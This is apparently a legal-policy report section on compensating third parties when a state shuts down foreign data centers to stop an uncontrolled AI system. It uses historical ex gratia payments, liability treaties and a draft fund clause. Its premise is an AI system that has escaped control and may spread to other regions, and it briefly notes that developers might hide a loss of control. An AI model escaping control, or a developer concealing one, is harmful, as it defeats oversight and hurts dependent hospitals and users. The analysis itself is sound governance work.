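A government that refuses to go to court may still agree to pay. States have often paid people they harmed abroad without admitting any legal duty to do so, which is called an ex gratia payment. D, whose legal claim is the weakest, has the most to gain from such a payment. States could also agree on payment rules before anyone takes down a data center, so that a hospital would not have to depend on A's goodwill.

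### Four payments without an admission of liability

| Event | Claimed | Paid or agreed | Recipient | Wording on liability | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lucky Dragon* (1954) | About $7 million, informally | $2 million | Japan's government, to distribute | "without reference to the question of legal liability" | 10 months |
| Cosmos 954 (1978) | C$6.04 million | C$3 million | Canada's government | None | 3 years 2 months |
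| Iran Air 655 (1988) | Iran left the amount to the International Court of Justice | $61.8 million for victims' heirs, in a $131.8 million settlement | Heirs of 248 Iranians | Regret, and no legal precedent | 7 years 7 months |
| Belgrade embassy (1999) | China demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation | $4.5 million for casualties; $28 million for property | The injured and the families of the dead; China's government | Casualty payment "voluntary" | Under 4 months for casualties; 7 months to agree on property |

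On 1 March 1954, ash from an American nuclear test at Bikini fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and injured members of its crew of 23. In *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident*, Drumright (1954) told the U.S. secretary of state that the American embassy had first proposed $150,000. Japan replied with an estimate of slightly over $7 million. Only about $800,000 of that was for direct damage, and the rest was for lost profit, lower prices and government spending.

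Japan's foreign ministry thought the United States was legally liable but chose not to press this, according to a telegram from the American ambassador, Allison (1954). A Japanese official asked the embassy to drop the wording on liability, but the embassy replied that the wording was essential. In the final note, reproduced by the U.S. State Department (1955), the United States offered $2 million "ex gratia" in full settlement of all claims by Japan and its nationals. Most of the money went to the tuna industry, and less than a tenth directly to the crew.

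D should cite this payment when it asks A to include the bank. The sum was two and a half times the direct damage, so it must have covered some commercial loss that Japan would have struggled to recover in court.

Canada's claim was more cautious. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the search and cleanup cost nearly C$14 million. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) shows that Canada asked for C$6.04 million. *After the Fall* explains that Canada left out the cost of staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. It still received only half of what it claimed. Canada had reserved the right to claim for damage it discovered later, but gave that up by accepting the money in settlement of "all matters" connected with the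 satellite.

The payment for Iran Air 655 took longest. The crew of a U.S. warship mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States offered money to the families within about a year, but it did not settle with Iran until February 1996. The $131.8 million settlement also covered unrelated Iranian claims. The heirs' share came to roughly $250,000 per victim. Briscoe reports in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* that none of the American money was to go to Iran's government.

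The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* preserves insured people's right to claim from their insurers. That provision is worth copying because it would protect the hospital and the bank if C and D signed a general release.

Iran's lawsuit may also have made payment easier. The U.S. Justice Department's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) concluded that a standing fund for judgments and settlements could pay the families because Iran had already sued and other countries were likely to. If A has a similar fund, C may help friendly officials in A by preparing a case.

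In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring 27. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) reports that American officials blamed outdated maps and failures in checking the target. The United States insisted on calling the $4.5 million it paid for the casualties a "voluntary humanitarian payment", while the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it compensation. A and C could likewise each describe a payment in terms that suit their own public.

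The two governments negotiated separately over property. The United States agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for American diplomatic buildings that protesters had damaged. Neither payment could go ahead until Congress approved the American one. The Defense Department paid for the casualties from money it already had, so those payments did not have to wait for Congress. C should ask A for the same arrangement, with A paying for the patients and the hospital's emergency costs first and everything else later.

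#### What the payments prove

These payments are weak evidence of *opinio juris*, because the United States took care not to suggest that it had a legal duty to pay. According to U.S. State Department records of the *Lucky Dragon* talks, an American official wanted to be fair without setting unfortunate precedents. In 1999 the State Department's legal adviser said that the Belgrade payment set no precedent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*. The Soviet Union did not mention liability, and Canada, unlike C, had a treaty to rely on.

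None of the four cases involved a successful plea of necessity either. The Bikini test is the closest, since the United States carried it out on purpose and harmed bystanders, but there was no emergency.

The payments show that a powerful state may pay even while it denies having any duty to do so. Japan received about 29 percent of its estimate and Canada about 50 percent of its claim. At those rates, C, D and E would receive between $8.6 million and $14.9 million of their $30 million. Two settlements are too few to predict a third, but an offer of $9 million would not be unusually low.

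### Treaties that already fix who pays

A treaty can require payment even for lawful acts, as the International Law Commission accepts, and this would close the gap that Article 27(b) leaves. C could then be paid without proving that the takedown was wrongful.

#### The *Torrey Canyon* and excessive measures

i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* begins its history of the 1969 Intervention Convention with the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil. It ran aground off southwest England on 18 March 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil, although the ship was registered in Liberia and lay outside British waters.

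Under the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a coastal state may take necessary measures against a foreign ship to prevent grave and imminent danger from oil pollution. Except in extreme urgency, it must first consult the other affected states and notify companies it knows the measures may harm. It must stop once the danger has passed. In 1973 states extended these powers to other harmful substances, according to a summary of the convention by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

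Article VI requires the state to pay only for damage from measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary. In the worked case, a similar rule would make A pay for the last 24 hours, which comes to $10 million if all three customers could claim. The bank probably could claim, because the Convention protects the "interests" of third states and companies as well as their rights. D would no longer have to find a right that A had violated.

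The procedure also favors claimants. If negotiations fail, either side can demand conciliation and then arbitration, and the acting state cannot refuse on the ground that nobody has first sued in its courts. But the Convention covers only the high seas. States have been much less willing to let others intervene on their territory, so B would have to accept far more than Liberia did.

The Convention also leaves the hospital unpaid for the first 48 hours. For oil, states addressed the equivalent problem in a second treaty, the 1969 convention on civil liability for oil pollution. It makes the shipowner liable, up to a limit and usually without proof of fault, for damage from the spill and for damage that other people cause by taking reasonable measures against it. The shipowner therefore pays for the side effects of a reasonable response, and the state pays for damage caused by going beyond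 what was reasonable.

#### Ships boarded on unfounded suspicion

Under Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it of piracy or certain other offenses. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the warship's state must compensate the ship for any loss, even though the boarding was lawful.

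This rule would help if A shut down a region and found no dangerous AI system there, but not in the worked case, where the danger was real. It also compensates the boarded ship, whose closest equivalent is the owner of the servers, and does not mention people waiting for the cargo.

A May 2026 judgment limits what A and B could agree between themselves. A special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled against Equatorial Guinea for seizing the tanker *Heroic Idun*. *Landmark Defense of Freedom of Navigation* (Gunn and Cyrson, 2026) describes the sum it ordered as the tribunal's largest ever. Equatorial Guinea had relied on a West and Central African code on fighting piracy. According to Reed Smith's *Landmark ITLOS judgment in the MT Heroic Idun No 2 case*, the chamber held that the code could not give its members extra powers over ships from states that had not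 signed it. Similarly, a takedown agreement between A and B would not take away C's rights. But it could give C new rights, because a treaty can benefit states outside it if its members intend that.

The Law of the Sea Convention also contains a rare promise to compensate for purely economic loss from a lawful activity. Under Article 151(10), which InforMEA reproduces, developing countries can receive compensation or other help if seabed mining seriously reduces their export earnings. A 1994 agreement replaced this with an economic assistance fund. The mining authority contributes to that fund only from money left over after its administrative costs. D should therefore check how a fund is financed before relying on it.

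#### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Canada based its satellite claim on the Space Liability Convention of 1972. Under the convention, a state that launches an object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove negligence. The convention covers death, injury and damage to property. Applied to a hosting shutdown, the same terms would cover a patient whose condition worsened or a wrecked server, but probably not the bank's lost profit.

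If the same rule applied to takedowns, A would have to pay no matter how good its reasons were. But a satellite launch is a poor comparison, because it creates a danger, while a takedown is meant to end one. Running the AI system is more like launching the satellite, which is an argument for making the developer pay.

The International Law Commission reached a similar view about dangerous industries in 2006, when it adopted principles on cross-border harm from lawful but hazardous activities. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation, normally by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to have insurance or other financial security. If that is not enough, an industry fund or the state should provide more money. The principles are not binding, and they concern activities that cause harm through physical consequences, so they fit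 a chemical leak better than software.

### What current AI proposals cover

Governments do not yet seem close to agreeing on compensation for harm from takedowns. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel might help C find out why its hospital lost service, but it does not set rules for payment. The UK Prime Minister's Office described its proposed Manchester Compact in November as covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would cover compensation without a separate clause. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, but not for harm from stopping them.

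The rules on stopping AI systems are incomplete. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve or when to restart. A payment agreement needs to settle all three, because A's bill depends on when it should have restored service and on whether the logs survive.

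*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers compensation funds and strict liability for harm that AI systems cause across borders, drawing on vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and other fields. It does not propose a particular institution, because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement hard to reach. An agreement limited to takedowns might be easier to reach, since any state whose hospitals use foreign servers could need it.

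### Choices for a takedown agreement

#### What triggers payment

If A must pay for every takedown, the 72-hour operation costs it $30 million and the 48-hour one costs $20 million, so A saves $10 million by choosing the narrower operation. If A must pay only for the excess, it owes $10 million for the 72-hour operation and nothing for the 48-hour one, so it saves the same amount.

Both rules therefore give A the same incentive to limit the operation, but only the first makes A pay $20 million for doing exactly what was necessary. A government facing serious danger might act anyway. But if thousands of the region's customers could claim, the bill could reach billions, and A might wait while the AI system spread to other regions. Other states would bear part of the harm from waiting, and A would have less reason to consider that part.

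If A pays only for harm beyond what was necessary, a tribunal has to decide how much was necessary, perhaps from secret evidence, and A may restart the region too early to avoid paying. A state that must pay for all the harm also has a reason to look for improvements that a tribunal would never notice, such as a way to keep the hospital's servers running.

The best compromise is to compensate outsiders for every takedown but charge A only for the excess. The agreement should judge A on what it knew or should have known at the time. If A had no reasonable grounds at all, it should pay for everything.

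#### Which losses count

Injuries, damaged property and extra expenses should be compensated first, because people need that money to recover from the outage. Lost profit is harder to prove and could quickly use up a fund. It makes sense to compensate it only when the state's shutdown went further than was justified.

Full compensation might lead customers to spend less on backups. The effect is probably small, since a bank needs a backup for ordinary failures, which are far more common than takedowns. Even so, most customers should bear the losses from the first 12 hours. Hospitals should be exempt, because they may have little money for a backup in a second region and their patients did not choose the provider.

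A cap on total payments would make it clear how much money the fund needs. If claims exceeded the cap, patients and hospitals should be paid before banks. Hospitals also need an early payment within days. Even the Belgrade casualties waited months. The fund should be able to reclaim an advance if the hospital exaggerated its costs, but not merely because A later proved that the takedown was necessary.

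#### Who pays and who decides

A controls the size of the operation, so it should pay for the excess. B should contribute if it ignored a warning that it had the time and means to act on. Otherwise B could leave the problem to A and let others bear the cost.

The developer should pay for the rest, as the shipowner does after an oil spill. This would give developers a reason to keep control of their systems, but a developer that had lost control might be tempted to hide it. Reducing the bill for developers that report promptly would help. The developer may be bankrupt or impossible to identify, so the agreement also needs a common fund. A levy on large AI developers and cloud companies could finance it, much as companies that receive oil by sea finance the international oil pollution funds.

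A duty to pay also gives A a reason to deny that it carried out the takedown. The fund should therefore pay victims as soon as it has good evidence that some state deliberately shut down the region, and work out which state later.

A standing panel of engineers could decide the technical facts, with arbitration if either side disagreed. The governments should choose the panel before any takedown, since A and C will find it hard to agree on its members afterwards.

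### A draft clause for the worked case

The following clause combines these choices. The figures in it are illustrative.

> This clause applies when a state stops the hosting of an AI system that it believes nobody controls, or orders a company to do so. The fund pays those who lose service outside that state for injury, damaged property and reasonable extra expense, but claimants other than patients and hospitals bear their losses from the first 12 hours. If any part of the takedown went beyond what was reasonably necessary, on the information the acting state had or should have had, that state reimburses the fund for that part and pays claimants their remaining losses from it, including lost profit. If the state had no reasonable grounds to act, it owes both for the whole takedown. Within 14 days of a claim, the fund advances half of a hospital's documented extra expense. The fund pays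 at most $1 billion for one takedown, and pays patients and hospitals first. It may recover its remaining cost from the AI system's developer, and up to a quarter of it from a host state that ignored a warning it could have acted on. A standing panel of engineers decides the facts within 60 days, after which any party or claimant may request arbitration without first suing in a national court. Payment is not an admission of breach, and claimants deduct it from any other compensation for the same loss.

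If the losses built up evenly and the panel found the last 24 hours unnecessary, the claimants would receive $20 million:

| Claimant | Loss | From the fund | Directly from A | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $6 million | $6 million | Nothing | $6 million |
| Bank | $20 million | $6.7 million | $4 million | $10.7 million |
| Registry | $4 million | $3.3 million | Nothing | $3.3 million |
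| Total | $30 million | $16 million | $4 million | $20 million |

A would also reimburse the fund $6 million for the last day, so A and the fund would each bear $10 million.

If A instead convinced the panel that it could not have known about the 48-hour operation, A would pay nothing and the fund would bear the full $16 million. The bank would lose the $4 million from A, but the hospital and the registry would receive the same amounts as before, so they could stay out of the argument about necessity. The fund, with $6 million at stake, could afford experts to test A's account.

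The clause works less well for the bank, which would still bear $9.3 million in losses. Most of that is profit lost in the first 48 hours, and the bank could insure against it. Even so, D would do far better than under general international law.

A would be the hardest state to persuade. If its plea of necessity covered the first 48 hours and it had no duty to pay for losses in that period, A would owe C and E $3.3 million under general law, compared with $10 million under the clause. Most of the difference is the bank's loss on the last day. In return for agreeing, A would avoid the risk that its plea failed completely, and its own hospitals could claim if another state took down a region they used. A state that can disable foreign data centers but relies mainly on its own might still refuse. The other governments could offer it advance consent to takedowns on their territory, which would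 be worth much more to A than $6.7 million.

The fund's $10 million share also depends on paragraph 6. B might contribute $2.5 million if it had ignored a warning, but the developer of an AI system that nobody controls may never be found. The levy therefore has to start before the first takedown, while the companies that might cause one can still pay.
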